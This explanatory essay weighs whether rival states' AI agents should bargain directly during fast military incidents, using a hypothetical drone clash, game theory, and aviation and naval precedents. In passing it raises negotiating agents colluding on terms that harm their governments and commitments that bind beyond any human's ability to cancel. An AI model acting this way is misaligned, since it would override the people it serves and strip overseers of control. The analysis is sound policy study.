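# Should the AI agents of rival principals negotiate directly in fast incidents?

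## The question and its terms

Automated systems belonging to rival states, armed forces and firms now operate in the same contested waters, computer networks and markets. When two of them clash, they can make dozens of moves before anyone on either side understands the first. One proposal is to let the systems exchange messages and settle the matter themselves. Other proposals would limit them to a few agreed signals, or halt them until people can take over. A hypothetical incident illustrates the choice.

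### Ten minutes at the line

State A flies a patrol of six unarmed drones along its side of a disputed line at sea. State B guards the other side with an automated system that controls radars, interceptor drones and a missile battery. One night the navigation unit on one of A's drones fails, and the drone drifts across the line. An exchange is one move by B's system and the response from A's system. In this hypothetical case, each exchange takes two seconds.

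- Second 0: the stray drone crosses.
- Second 2: B's system has locked a fire-control radar, the kind that guides missiles, onto the intruder. A's patrol software has registered the lock as a threat and ordered the two nearest drones to jam that radar.
- Second 4: B's system now has a blinded radar and three suspicious craft where it had one. It has switched on a second radar and launched two interceptors. A's software has sent the remaining three drones towards the line and alerted a missile battery on A's coast.
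- Second 6: B's system has marked the coastal battery as a target. The battery has gone from standby to ready.
- Second 40: a watch officer in A reads the first alert. Twenty exchanges have passed.
- Minute 10: an official with the authority to call off the patrol, or to telephone B, is ready to act.

Ten minutes is 600 seconds, which leaves room for 300 exchanges at two seconds each. These figures are made up, and a real clash could run slower or faster. The ratio between machine time and human time is what matters. Even an official who needed only five minutes would arrive after 150 exchanges.

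Meanwhile, the sensors on the other five drones place the stray three kilometres from where its own navigation unit places it. This discrepancy would explain the incident, but A's software has access to it and B's system does not.

A and B are the principals here. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for whoever an agent acts for, whether a person, a group or some other entity, so a firm whose software trades shares is also a principal. An agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions for its principal without approval of each step. B's guard system would count as an agent even if it were only a long table of if-then rules. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that newer agents built on large language models plan their own route to a broad goal, and that the same input does not always produce the same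 output. A rule table can send a signal, but bargaining over terms that nobody foresaw takes something closer to the newer kind of agent.

A fast incident is a clash between rivals' systems in which consequential moves come faster than the people responsible can understand and respond to them. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, speaking to 80,000 Hours, called the worst case a "flash war", by analogy with flash crashes in financial markets.

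Escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), from the American research organisation RAND, adds that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. The participants need not agree on where the thresholds lie. B may treat a radar lock as routine, while A treats it as the last step before a shot. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separates two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation starts from an accident or unplanned incident, and inadvertent escalation starts from a planned action whose effect whoever took it did not foresee. The drone's crossing was an accident, but almost everything after it was inadvertent, since each move followed a rule that one of the two governments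 had approved.

### How two defensive rules form a loop

Under A's rule, its software shields any craft that a fire-control radar has locked onto. Under B's rule, its system strengthens the watch whenever a foreign craft crosses the line or jams a radar. Both rules are defensive, and neither would be triggered by a passive neighbour. But when both are in force, each rule can trigger the other. Shielding involves jamming, which triggers B's rule, and a stronger watch leads to more radar locks, which trigger A's. After the first few seconds, the exchanges would continue even if the stray drone fell into the sea.

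Small differences in how strongly each side responds can determine whether a clash escalates or fades. Suppose B's system answers each move with *b* times the force it met, and A's software with *a* times. Each exchange then multiplies the intensity of the clash by *a* × *b*. If both sides answer with five per cent more force than they met, the factor is 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10. The intensity doubles every seven exchanges, or roughly every fourteen seconds, and after one minute it is almost nineteen times its starting level. If both answer with five per cent less, the factor is about 0.90, and after a minute the intensity is less than a twentieth of its starting level. Real forces move in steps and have a limited number of drones, so the growth would stop at some point, but the clash could have escalated to a missile launch by then.

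The product *a* × *b* also depends on both sides. If A's responses are ten per cent weaker than the actions they answer and B's are five per cent stronger, the clash fades, although B overreacts every time. Neither government knows the other's number, so neither can detect an escalating loop by testing its own rule alone.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* likens such a clash to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison suits a system whose goal is to win, but the drone incident can happen without that goal, since neither rule aims at winning anything.

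Human crews might have broken the loop early. A pilot can work from an instruction as loose as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an example from CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). An autonomous system follows its programmed rules even when they no longer make sense, so a government that deploys one in a crisis limits its own options in advance. *AI and International Stability* also notes that nobody can recall a craft that has lost its link to its controllers. If the stray drone's radio has failed along with its navigation unit, A's official may reach a sensible decision at minute ten and be unable to carry it out.

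### What the two systems could tell each other

A direct channel is a link over which rivals' agents exchange messages without a person relaying them. Governments could have no such channel or allow one to varying degrees, and the drone incident would go differently in each case.

Without a channel, each system can judge the other only by its conduct. B's system has to infer A's purpose from three drones approaching the line and a jammed radar, and it will most likely infer an attack. A could stop jamming to show good faith, but B's system might equally interpret that as a breakdown or a trick.

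Fixed signals are the smallest step up. Each is a message from a short agreed list with one agreed meaning, such as "this vehicle is out of control". Ships have long had a signal for being "not under command", the collision rules' term for a vessel that, as Atlantic Maritime Academy explains, its captain cannot control for whatever reason. At second 4, A's software could send the out-of-control signal with the stray's position, and B's system could acknowledge it. Neither could explain why two more drones were approaching, or ask the other to wait a minute, unless the list included a signal for that. The signal also has an effect only if B's government has already written a response to it into its rule, for instance to keep tracking the craft but add no forces for the next sixty seconds.

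A pre-authorised menu lets the agents trade from a list of offers and concessions that each principal has approved in advance. A's government might permit its agent to stop jamming for a minute, to pull the patrol back by up to ten kilometres, or to let B shoot down the stray without any reply. B's government might permit its agent to switch a fire-control radar to ordinary search, or to hold its interceptors on the ground for five minutes. By second 10, the two agents could have agreed to stop the jamming and return the radar to search. Officials can check a menu beforehand if it is short. Eight items on each side make 64 one-for-one swaps, which a committee could read in an afternoon. If each side may combine up to three items, there are 8,464 possible bargains.

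In open negotiation there is no list, so the agents exchange proposals freely and may devise terms nobody wrote down beforehand. A's agent could pass on the stray's diagnostic data, propose a strip of sea through which the drone may drift until its power runs out, and offer to keep all patrols out of that strip for two days. This might well be the best settlement available, but the last term commits A's navy to something no official in A has approved, and for much longer than the incident lasts.

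### Why rivals are a special case

Software agents constantly pass messages to one another, and mostly this raises no question of trust because one owner runs them all. If one of A's drones broadcasts that its navigation has failed, the other five can believe it. Hammond and colleagues observe that among agents with the same goal, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none gains by lying. Such agents can still fail to coordinate, for instance when they have learned incompatible conventions, but better communication is the obvious remedy. Allies are in a fairly similar position. They can share codes and test their systems together in peacetime, even if they quarrel over who should bear a risk.

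The same broadcast is less reliable between A and B. A would send "this vehicle is out of control" after a genuine fault, but it might also send it after flying the drone across on purpose. CNAS notes that a state may provoke an uncrewed system to observe how its programming reacts, which could give A a reason to cross deliberately. B's agent therefore needs some way to test whether the message is true, which A's own drones do not need when they communicate with each other.

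Rivals can still have interests in common. Hammond and colleagues hold that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, the parties' aims are neither identical nor completely opposed. The two governments in the drone incident fit that description. They disagree about where the line runs, who should back off first and who keeps the wreckage, but both would rank a war over a broken navigation unit among the worst outcomes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that Cold War adversaries adopted confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and agreed conduct, because they shared an interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. He thinks the United States and China may share that interest today. According to CNAS's 2021 analysis, Washington and Moscow both accepted that war might come, but wanted any war to result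 from a decision rather than a mistake.

That shared interest also limits the question to incidents in which neither principal wants the fight that its systems are drifting into. It excludes cases in which a government has chosen to escalate, because no channel will restrain that government.

### Three answers, and where they part

The most permissive answer is to let the agents negotiate, either freely or from a menu of options, because only software is quick enough to end a clash that software is driving. A more cautious answer is to let them send only fixed signals, on the view that the main danger is misreading, which a short, unambiguous message can correct without giving a machine the power to make concessions. The third answer is to stop the machines with circuit breakers and leave the talking to people over a hotline. Circuit breakers are rules that halt or slow automated activity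 when it crosses a set limit. A hotline is a standing link between rival governments, like the AI incident channel described in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

People who hold these views disagree more about facts than about values. One important question is whether B's agent can tell a true message from a false one. If it cannot, a bargain is of little use and even the out-of-control signal becomes a cover for probing, which strengthens the case for a circuit breaker. Another is whether the loop between fast systems usually settles down unaided, as it does in the arithmetic above whenever *a* × *b* stays below one. If so, a channel brings new risks for a small gain, but doing nothing is reckless if the loop usually spirals.

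It is also uncertain whether talk between agents would calm a clash. An agent that can make offers can also make threats, and a threat at second 10 may just trigger another response under the other side's rule. A principal also cannot assume that its negotiating agent serves it. The agent might concede too much to get a deal, or the two agents might agree on terms that suit them both but harm their governments or a third country. An official who arrives at minute ten, after 300 exchanges, may find a settlement already in force. How much of it that official could still understand, refuse or undo matters for all three answers, including the one that relies on people from the start.

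## The case for letting the agents negotiate

The case for letting agents bargain, freely or from a menu, rests on three claims: people arrive too late to settle a fast incident, systems that cannot communicate mistake faults for attacks, and software can bind its owner to a promise in ways that a person cannot. An official who finds a settlement in force at minute ten may dislike its terms, but without it one side might have launched a missile in the first minute.

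Nobody seems to have defended the whole position in print. Its parts come mostly from game theorists who work on delegated bargaining and from cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can help parties with partly conflicting interests reach outcomes that suit them all. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) distinguishes "vertical" coordination, whether an agent serves its own principal, from "horizontal" coordination, whether two principals can avoid a bad result even if both agents serve them well. The nearest policy essay, the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024), is about preparing for negotiations. In it, Gerald McMahon imagines officials practising on simulated copies of foreign leaders.

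### People arrive too late

Dafoe and colleagues recount that during the Cuban Missile Crisis a diplomatic message could take more than twelve hours to process, and that Washington and Moscow later installed their hotline to shorten the wait. But a hotline does not reduce the time an official needs to work out what has happened.

A message takes between three and twenty-three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA sends its Perseverance rover high-level guidance and lets the rover steer itself. A pre-authorised menu would divide the work in a similar way. A's officials would approve the options in peacetime, and the agent would choose among them at second 4. The comparison is limited, though, because the rover has no rival looking for weaknesses in its instructions.

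Even an official who responds in time may add little. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile-defence system that shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 war in Iraq, killing both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it but decided to trust it. At the disputed line, thirty exchanges would take place in that time. The case suggests that human supervision can fail when people have so little time, but it is awkward for advocates of negotiation because the automated system made the first mistake.

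Whether an official acts too late also depends on the rules in force. If both sides' forces froze four seconds into an incident, an official who was ready at ten minutes would not be too late. Because humans are slow, something automatic has to act in the first minute, but it could be either a bargaining agent or a mechanism that halts the forces.

### A fault that looks like an attack

Game theorists study misread faults with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1.

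Tit-for-tat is a well-known strategy for playing this game over many rounds. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players who make no errors cooperate forever and get 3 each per round. If A means to cooperate in round 5 but a fault makes it defect, B copies the defection in round 6, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 7 they swap roles. They keep taking turns defecting, at an average of 2.5 each per round, until another fault either restores mutual cooperation or leads to steady mutual defection at 2 each.

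Better engineering only postpones this. If each player misfires at random at the same small rate, over a long enough run they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves. They again average 2.5, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three repairs:

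- Generosity lets some defections go unanswered. If each player forgives one defection in three, a feud lasts for two retaliations on average.
- Contrition applies to a player who has defected by mistake. That player accepts the retaliation without answering it, so the feud ends after one.
- A strategy called Pavlov changes its move whenever the last round paid badly. After A's fault, B switches to defection, both do badly, and both return to cooperation.

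Evidence from tournaments, simulations and theory suggests that modified versions of tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation despite noise. A generous version did very well against players who had not adapted to noise, and Wu and Axelrod found that a contrite version restored cooperation even faster among players who had adapted.

None of these repairs requires a message. B's government could write some generosity into its rule, which would push *b* below one in the earlier arithmetic. The argument for a channel therefore has to rest on the limits of silent repair. A generous rule forgives deliberate probes as well as faults, so a rival that learns the rate of forgiveness can exploit it. Contrition works only if the side at fault knows that it is at fault. A's software could detect the fault, since five drones contradict the sixth. But if B's radar had misplaced a drone that never crossed, neither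 side would think it was at fault, and the feud would continue. A message with the drone's position would at least give B's system something to compare with its own reading. Mistakes are also less serious in the repeated game than at the disputed line, because a mistake in the game means losing a point or two and play goes on.

Still, a short fixed signal could carry most of that information, so the need to correct misreadings is a good reason to have a channel but a weak reason to let agents make concessions over it. The argument for bargaining depends much more on commitment.

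### Promises between programs

If two players meet only once, talking does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because either can break a promise to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a conditional commitment would solve it. If one player could bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other would want to cooperate too.

People find it hard to bind themselves in this way, but it may be easier for software. Hammond and colleagues give the example of erasing a secret from memory, which a program can be built to do but a person cannot do on demand.

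In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games played by programs that can read each other's code before they move. Critch (2016) describes the idea, which has precursors from the 1980s, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Each principal submits a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One very short program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

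Suppose A and B both submit this program. Each copy finds that the two texts match and cooperates, so each side gets 3. If A had submitted a program that always defects, hoping for 4, B's program would have found a mismatch and defected too, leaving A with 2. Any program except an exact copy would meet defection and earn A at most 2, and the same holds for B. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by replacing its own program while the other's stays the same. The players cooperate even though they meet only once and can't punish a cheat in later rounds.

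The short program is brittle. Critch notes that adding a harmless comment to one copy would break the match, and two rival navies are unlikely to write identical software anyway. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that instead look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. These programs can differ from each other, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. Language models can already do much of the code reading this requires. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted Python programs that take each other's source code as input, and the best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about such code.

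Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the general result that any stable pair of fixed moves in the original game stays stable when programs play it. Someone would therefore have to steer A and B towards the cooperative pair beforehand.

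### Instructions that leave nobody worse off

In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides know which deal to aim for. The drone incident looks more like chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can announce that she will go straight, and the other can pretend not to hear. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why a binding deal to toss a coin to decide who swerves may not help. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither expects to gain from the toss. Each also has a reason to claim to expect this even if she doesn't.

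A safe Pareto improvement changes the delegates' instructions so that neither principal ends up worse off, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done. The principals therefore don't have to argue over who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is always the better choice, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So both commissions send armies, and if both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

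The parliaments can improve on this without guessing what the commissions will do. They tell both commissions to leave the armies at home, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each commission then faces the same choice as before, with the same numbers attached, and should choose as it would have chosen. Only the real consequences differ (Aliceland's payoff comes first):

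| What the commissions choose | Ordinary instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, the new instructions prevent a war in one case out of sixteen.

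The arrangement depends on the commissions falsely believing that clashing demands would do harm. If they knew a clash was harmless, both would always demand and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to win 2 would then refuse the arrangement.

At the disputed line, the equivalent might be to instruct both agents to bargain exactly as hard as before, but to freeze all forces for ten minutes if their demands prove incompatible. Both agents would have to score the freeze as though it were an exchange of fire. The theory assumes that delegates play two games alike whenever the games have the same structure, which is a strong assumption for real software. An agent built on a language model might well push harder once it could tell that no shots would follow. In the journal version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates have no conflicting interests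 of their own. Pricing software and bargaining agents cast some doubt on that assumption.

### Rivals will not show each other their code

All of this requires each side to check what the other has told its agent. If Aliceland left its army at home and Bobbesia did not, Aliceland would lose 5 and Bobbesia would gain 5. So each parliament has to make its new instructions conditional on the other's, which only works if they can verify each other's instructions.

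Armed forces have good reasons to refuse inspection. If B had A's source code, it could search for an input that makes A's patrol retreat or jam its own side. A could also show one program and run another. Hammond and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, concede that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet.

One reply is third-party attestation, in which an outside body examines both agents and certifies one narrow fact about each, such as that A's agent will stop jamming once B's radar returns to search. Cryptography might reduce what the inspectors need to see. Dafoe and colleagues describe "structured transparency", in which an owner permits one use of some information and keeps the rest private. With attestation, each side would have to trust the inspector instead of its rival, which may be progress, but every software update would require a new certificate.

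The outside party could also take over part of the decision. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), players can hand their moves to a mediator that changes them only to benefit those who delegated. With two players, delegating a move never leaves a player worse off than making it directly. But the mediator would have to know how much each side values each outcome, and a navy is unlikely to disclose how badly it wants to avoid a fight.

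Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use no code and rely on promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do. In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each chooses between sending its navy and making a diplomatic claim. They first promise what they will do for each combination of choices. Then, instead of acting, both write their choice on paper and reveal the papers together. If only one country wrote "navy", for example, a lottery weighted two to one in its favour decides who takes the whole seaway. The lottery is worth 5 to that country on average, as much as winning the original dispute, and 2 to the other, which would otherwise have got nothing. The loss from a clash between navies falls by about half.

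According to the paper, courts or damage to reputation could enforce such promises. No court could compel A and B during an incident, and reputation works slowly. But compliance with several items on the menu is visible almost at once. A's sensors can detect within seconds that a radar has returned to search mode, and B's operators can tell that the jamming has stopped without seeing A's source code. The agents could trade small steps like these, so that neither side would lose much if the other cheated. A promise to keep patrols away for two days can't be checked in this way during the incident.

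### The race to commit first

A more serious objection is that commitment works just as well for threats. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that an agent which weighs only consequences will usually give in to a threat it believes, because resisting would leave it worse off. The agent that binds itself first therefore gets the better deal, so every agent has a reason to commit early, before it has learned much. In the game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

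The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives a bargaining version in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, and each learns of the other's move only after a delay. The demands total 120 per cent, and neither side can back down. In the drone incident, a two-second delay would be enough. At second 8, A's agent binds itself to keep jamming until the radar is switched off, while B's binds itself to keep the radar on until the jamming stops. By second 10 they are in a deadlock that did not exist when they could not talk.

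Kokotajlo calls his claims strong but weakly held, and says he is not certain the problem is a big one. He answers the objection that damaging fights are fairly rare among people by saying that software can make more drastic and more believable commitments. The question remains open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, includes a note added within days that reports a potentially fatal flaw in its argument.

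Defenders of negotiation can answer by proposing a mandate that forbids threats. Hammond and colleagues recommend settling in advance which kinds of commitment AI systems may make, and in which domains. Defining a threat takes some care, since even the cooperative program in the prisoner's dilemma contains the words "otherwise, defect". A workable test might compare the penalty with what would have happened without a channel. "Otherwise our usual rule applies" would pass, but "Otherwise we launch" would fail unless the usual rule already called for a launch. This test would rule out the most dangerous commitments but not the deadlock at second 8, because both agents there merely promised to carry on. Both an expiry time of one minute and a short delay before commitments become binding would help with that.

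Safe Pareto improvements are another answer, since they make a clash of commitments less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that they might not be adopted. A government might fear that its rival will demand more once a failed bargain no longer means war, and the two sides might disagree over which improvement to use. Hasty earlier commitments could also rule the option out. These obstacles are a reason to agree on the improvements in peacetime.

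Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are believable only to the extent that no person can intervene, and none of the replies resolves this difficulty. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated, and such a guarantee deters only if it is hard to call off. Similarly, a promise that A's official can cancel at minute ten is worth less to B than one that nobody can cancel. The loss is small for a pause in jamming, which has served its purpose by then, but a two-day exclusion zone loses most of its value. The case for bargaining is therefore much stronger for a short menu of visible, reversible steps than for open negotiation.

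## The case for fixed signals only

Even a short list of reversible steps lets a machine concede something on its government's behalf. Advocates of fixed signals would remove the list and keep the radio link. A's software could send "this vehicle is out of control" with a position, and B's could acknowledge it, but neither could make an offer. Rules that the two governments had settled in peacetime would determine what happened next.

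The people closest to this view come from naval and air safety rather than the study of bargaining. Thomas Shugart's 2024 CNAS report on uncrewed craft proposes standard signals, radio frequencies on which the craft can reach crewed ships and aircraft, and a way to indicate loss of control. Shugart is a retired American submarine officer. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a 2021 CNAS paper. Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, urged governments to start preparing such an agreement because accidents with these systems are inevitable. All of these proposals give machines rules to follow and facts to announce, but none provides for bargaining between them.

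### Rules borrowed from the sea

European states used prize law, which began in the 12th century, to settle which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships should mark themselves, and what would happen to captured cargo and crews. Horowitz and Scharre see a parallel with autonomous craft, since a warship or privateer far from port also acted on standing rules when nobody at home could direct it.

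A more recent model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to reduce dangerous encounters between their navies. It relied heavily on collision rules, signals and radio frequencies that mariners already used. According to CNAS, collisions and near-collisions between the two navies became fewer and less severe, although Soviet warships were still deliberately "shouldering" American ones in the 1980s. The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea serves a similar purpose for navies in the western Pacific. The United States and China draw on it in their own memoranda on air and sea encounters.

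These agreements assume that people are aboard. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, notes that the 2014 US-Chinese memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its crew, but there is no rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The Code has no procedure for communicating with an uncrewed vessel. Other rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting a lookout.

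Shugart would fill these gaps with a signal for a craft that has "gone rogue" and a promise not to blind or jam uncrewed craft. At the disputed line, A's software could have sent that signal at second 2. The promise would have helped less, because it protects uncrewed craft and A's drones were jamming one of B's radars, which may well have been on the shore.

Rivals will not show each other their code, which is a problem for negotiation but not for rules of this kind, because B can watch what A's drones do without knowing how A programmed them. CNAS recommends rules about things the other side can check against its own sensor readings, such as a craft's position, speed, lights and broadcasts. It advises against rules about whether a person or a program is steering, or about when a craft will shoot, because outsiders cannot readily check either.

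That advice counts against one of Horowitz and Scharre's own suggestions, which is to use paint, lights or radio to show a craft's level of autonomy. Anyone can paint a false label, whereas a fighter pilot who tips a wing shows the actual missiles underneath. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this difficulty and add that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

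### How two airliners agree

The best working example of machines that coordinate by fixed signals is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which large airliners carry. It is a last resort for cases in which pilots and air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart, and it needs no help from the ground. When both aircraft have it, the exchange goes as follows:

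1. Each unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. The replies give it their distance, bearing and altitude.
2. The unit divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time left before the closest approach. Two jets 12 nautical miles apart that are closing at 900 knots have 48 seconds. At cruising altitude, this triggers the warning "Traffic, traffic". The crews should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre yet.
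3. At 35 seconds, the unit treats the other aircraft as a threat. It projects both flight paths and compares a climb with a descent. At most cruising altitudes it aims for at least 600 feet of vertical separation, preferably without crossing the other aircraft's altitude.
4. Before choosing, it checks whether the other unit has already announced a choice. If so, it normally takes the opposite direction. If not, it makes its own choice and sends a message that rules out the same direction for the other aircraft. A unit that has chosen to climb sends, in effect, "don't climb", and repeats this every second.
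5. One unit usually detects the threat slightly earlier and so chooses first. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the unit whose transponder has the higher identification number switches.

The pilots then hear "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", and the design assumes they will start the manoeuvre within five seconds. If the situation changes, the unit with the lower number can reverse both instructions, but only once.

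Neither unit sends a reason for its choice or a request for anything in return. The tie-break ignores the aircraft's size and nationality, and whose mistake caused the danger. Since either aircraft may have to give way, and loses almost nothing by doing so, an arbitrary rule is good enough.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both, working alone at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and his main telephone line. The timeline below follows *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case history from the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

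| Seconds before impact | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Orders the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 38 | | Pilot in command announces a descent | |
| 36 | | TCAS: "Climb"; the crew descends | TCAS: "Descend"; the crew descends |
| 29 | Repeats the order to descend | | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 19 | Places the Boeing to the Tupolev's right, though it is on the left | | |
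| 13 | Busy at the other screen | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 8 | | TCAS: "Increase climb" | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend 36 seconds before the collision. But the controller had ordered the Tupolev to descend seven seconds before its TCAS unit instructed it to climb. The copilot objected that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

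Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted. The Boeing crew's manual drew on American guidance that clearly put TCAS first.

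German investigators identified two immediate causes of the collision in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which for years had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. International and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The only notice of a TCAS instruction in Zurich was the Boeing crew's radio call, which came while the controller was at the other screen. The investigators recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

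A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had already exposed the problem. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him instead of TCAS, while TCAS told the other aircraft's crew to descend, so both aircraft descended. The 747 avoided a collision by diving abruptly, which seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendation that pilots always follow TCAS reached the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

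ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, effective that November, stressing that pilots should follow a TCAS instruction and never manoeuvre against it. Version 7.1 of TCAS, published in 2008, is better at reversing its instructions when one crew flies the wrong way. It also replaced the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old phrase always meant climbing or descending more slowly, but some pilots had responded by doing the opposite.

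Rival governments would have to settle the same question of precedence. Suppose B's software acknowledges A's out-of-control signal and stops adding forces, but an officer in B then sends an interceptor forward. A's system would register a broken commitment and could not detect that a person had overruled the software. Both governments therefore have to adopt the same rule for which instruction takes precedence, along with the list of signals.

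### Testing the idea at sea and in the air

CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tested Shugart's proposals in a tabletop exercise. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, a crisis in the South China Sea set six years ahead. The United States had sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines, and both it and China had deployed large fleets of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. The proposals ranged from an American declaration of good conduct to an extensive agreement with China.

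The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them or broke its word. Shugart told Breaking Defense that Washington would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Predictable conduct by one side would also remove one source of accidents. Rules that one side can adopt alone have an advantage over negotiation, which needs a willing partner.

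The exercise also suggested that the measures might fail in a full-blown crisis. As Shugart explains, losing a drone stirs less emotion than losing a crew, so a government can attack a drone to apply pressure without killing anyone. Uncrewed craft therefore provide a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, and either side might set the rules aside to use it. The draft measures in CNAS's report let either government exempt its uncrewed craft at any time from every rule except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons.

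Fixed signals would most easily handle an accident in calm times, when the governments had no reason to suspend them. In the third week of a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous, the signals might already be switched off. This weakness is serious, but the evidence for it is thin. A tabletop exercise shows only how experts expect governments to behave, and few experts had thought about the subject. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop on such measures, part of a project the charity had supported with $100,000. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it.

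Another limit concerns uncrewed aircraft. On 14 March 2023, two crewed Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel and flew in front of it, and one struck its propeller. The drone crashed into the sea. Shugart writes that the fighters' conduct would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

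Extending the agreement to drones would close that gap, but it probably would not have saved the Reaper. CNAS concedes this, since no agreement stops a state that wants to break it. The interference was deliberate, so there was no misunderstanding for a clearer signal from the drone to correct. The case is weaker evidence about two automated systems, because people were flying the aircraft on both sides.

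Panter, in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, thinks the Russians probably understood that American retaliation was unlikely, because wrecking a drone is less serious than killing people. He contrasts the collision with an incident in late 2022, when Russian aircraft nearly shot down a crewed British surveillance plane. American officials later indicated that the consequences could have been severe. A signal meaning "nobody is aboard" might therefore make an air-defence system less likely to fire in alarm, or it might encourage a deliberate attack by showing that retaliation is unlikely.

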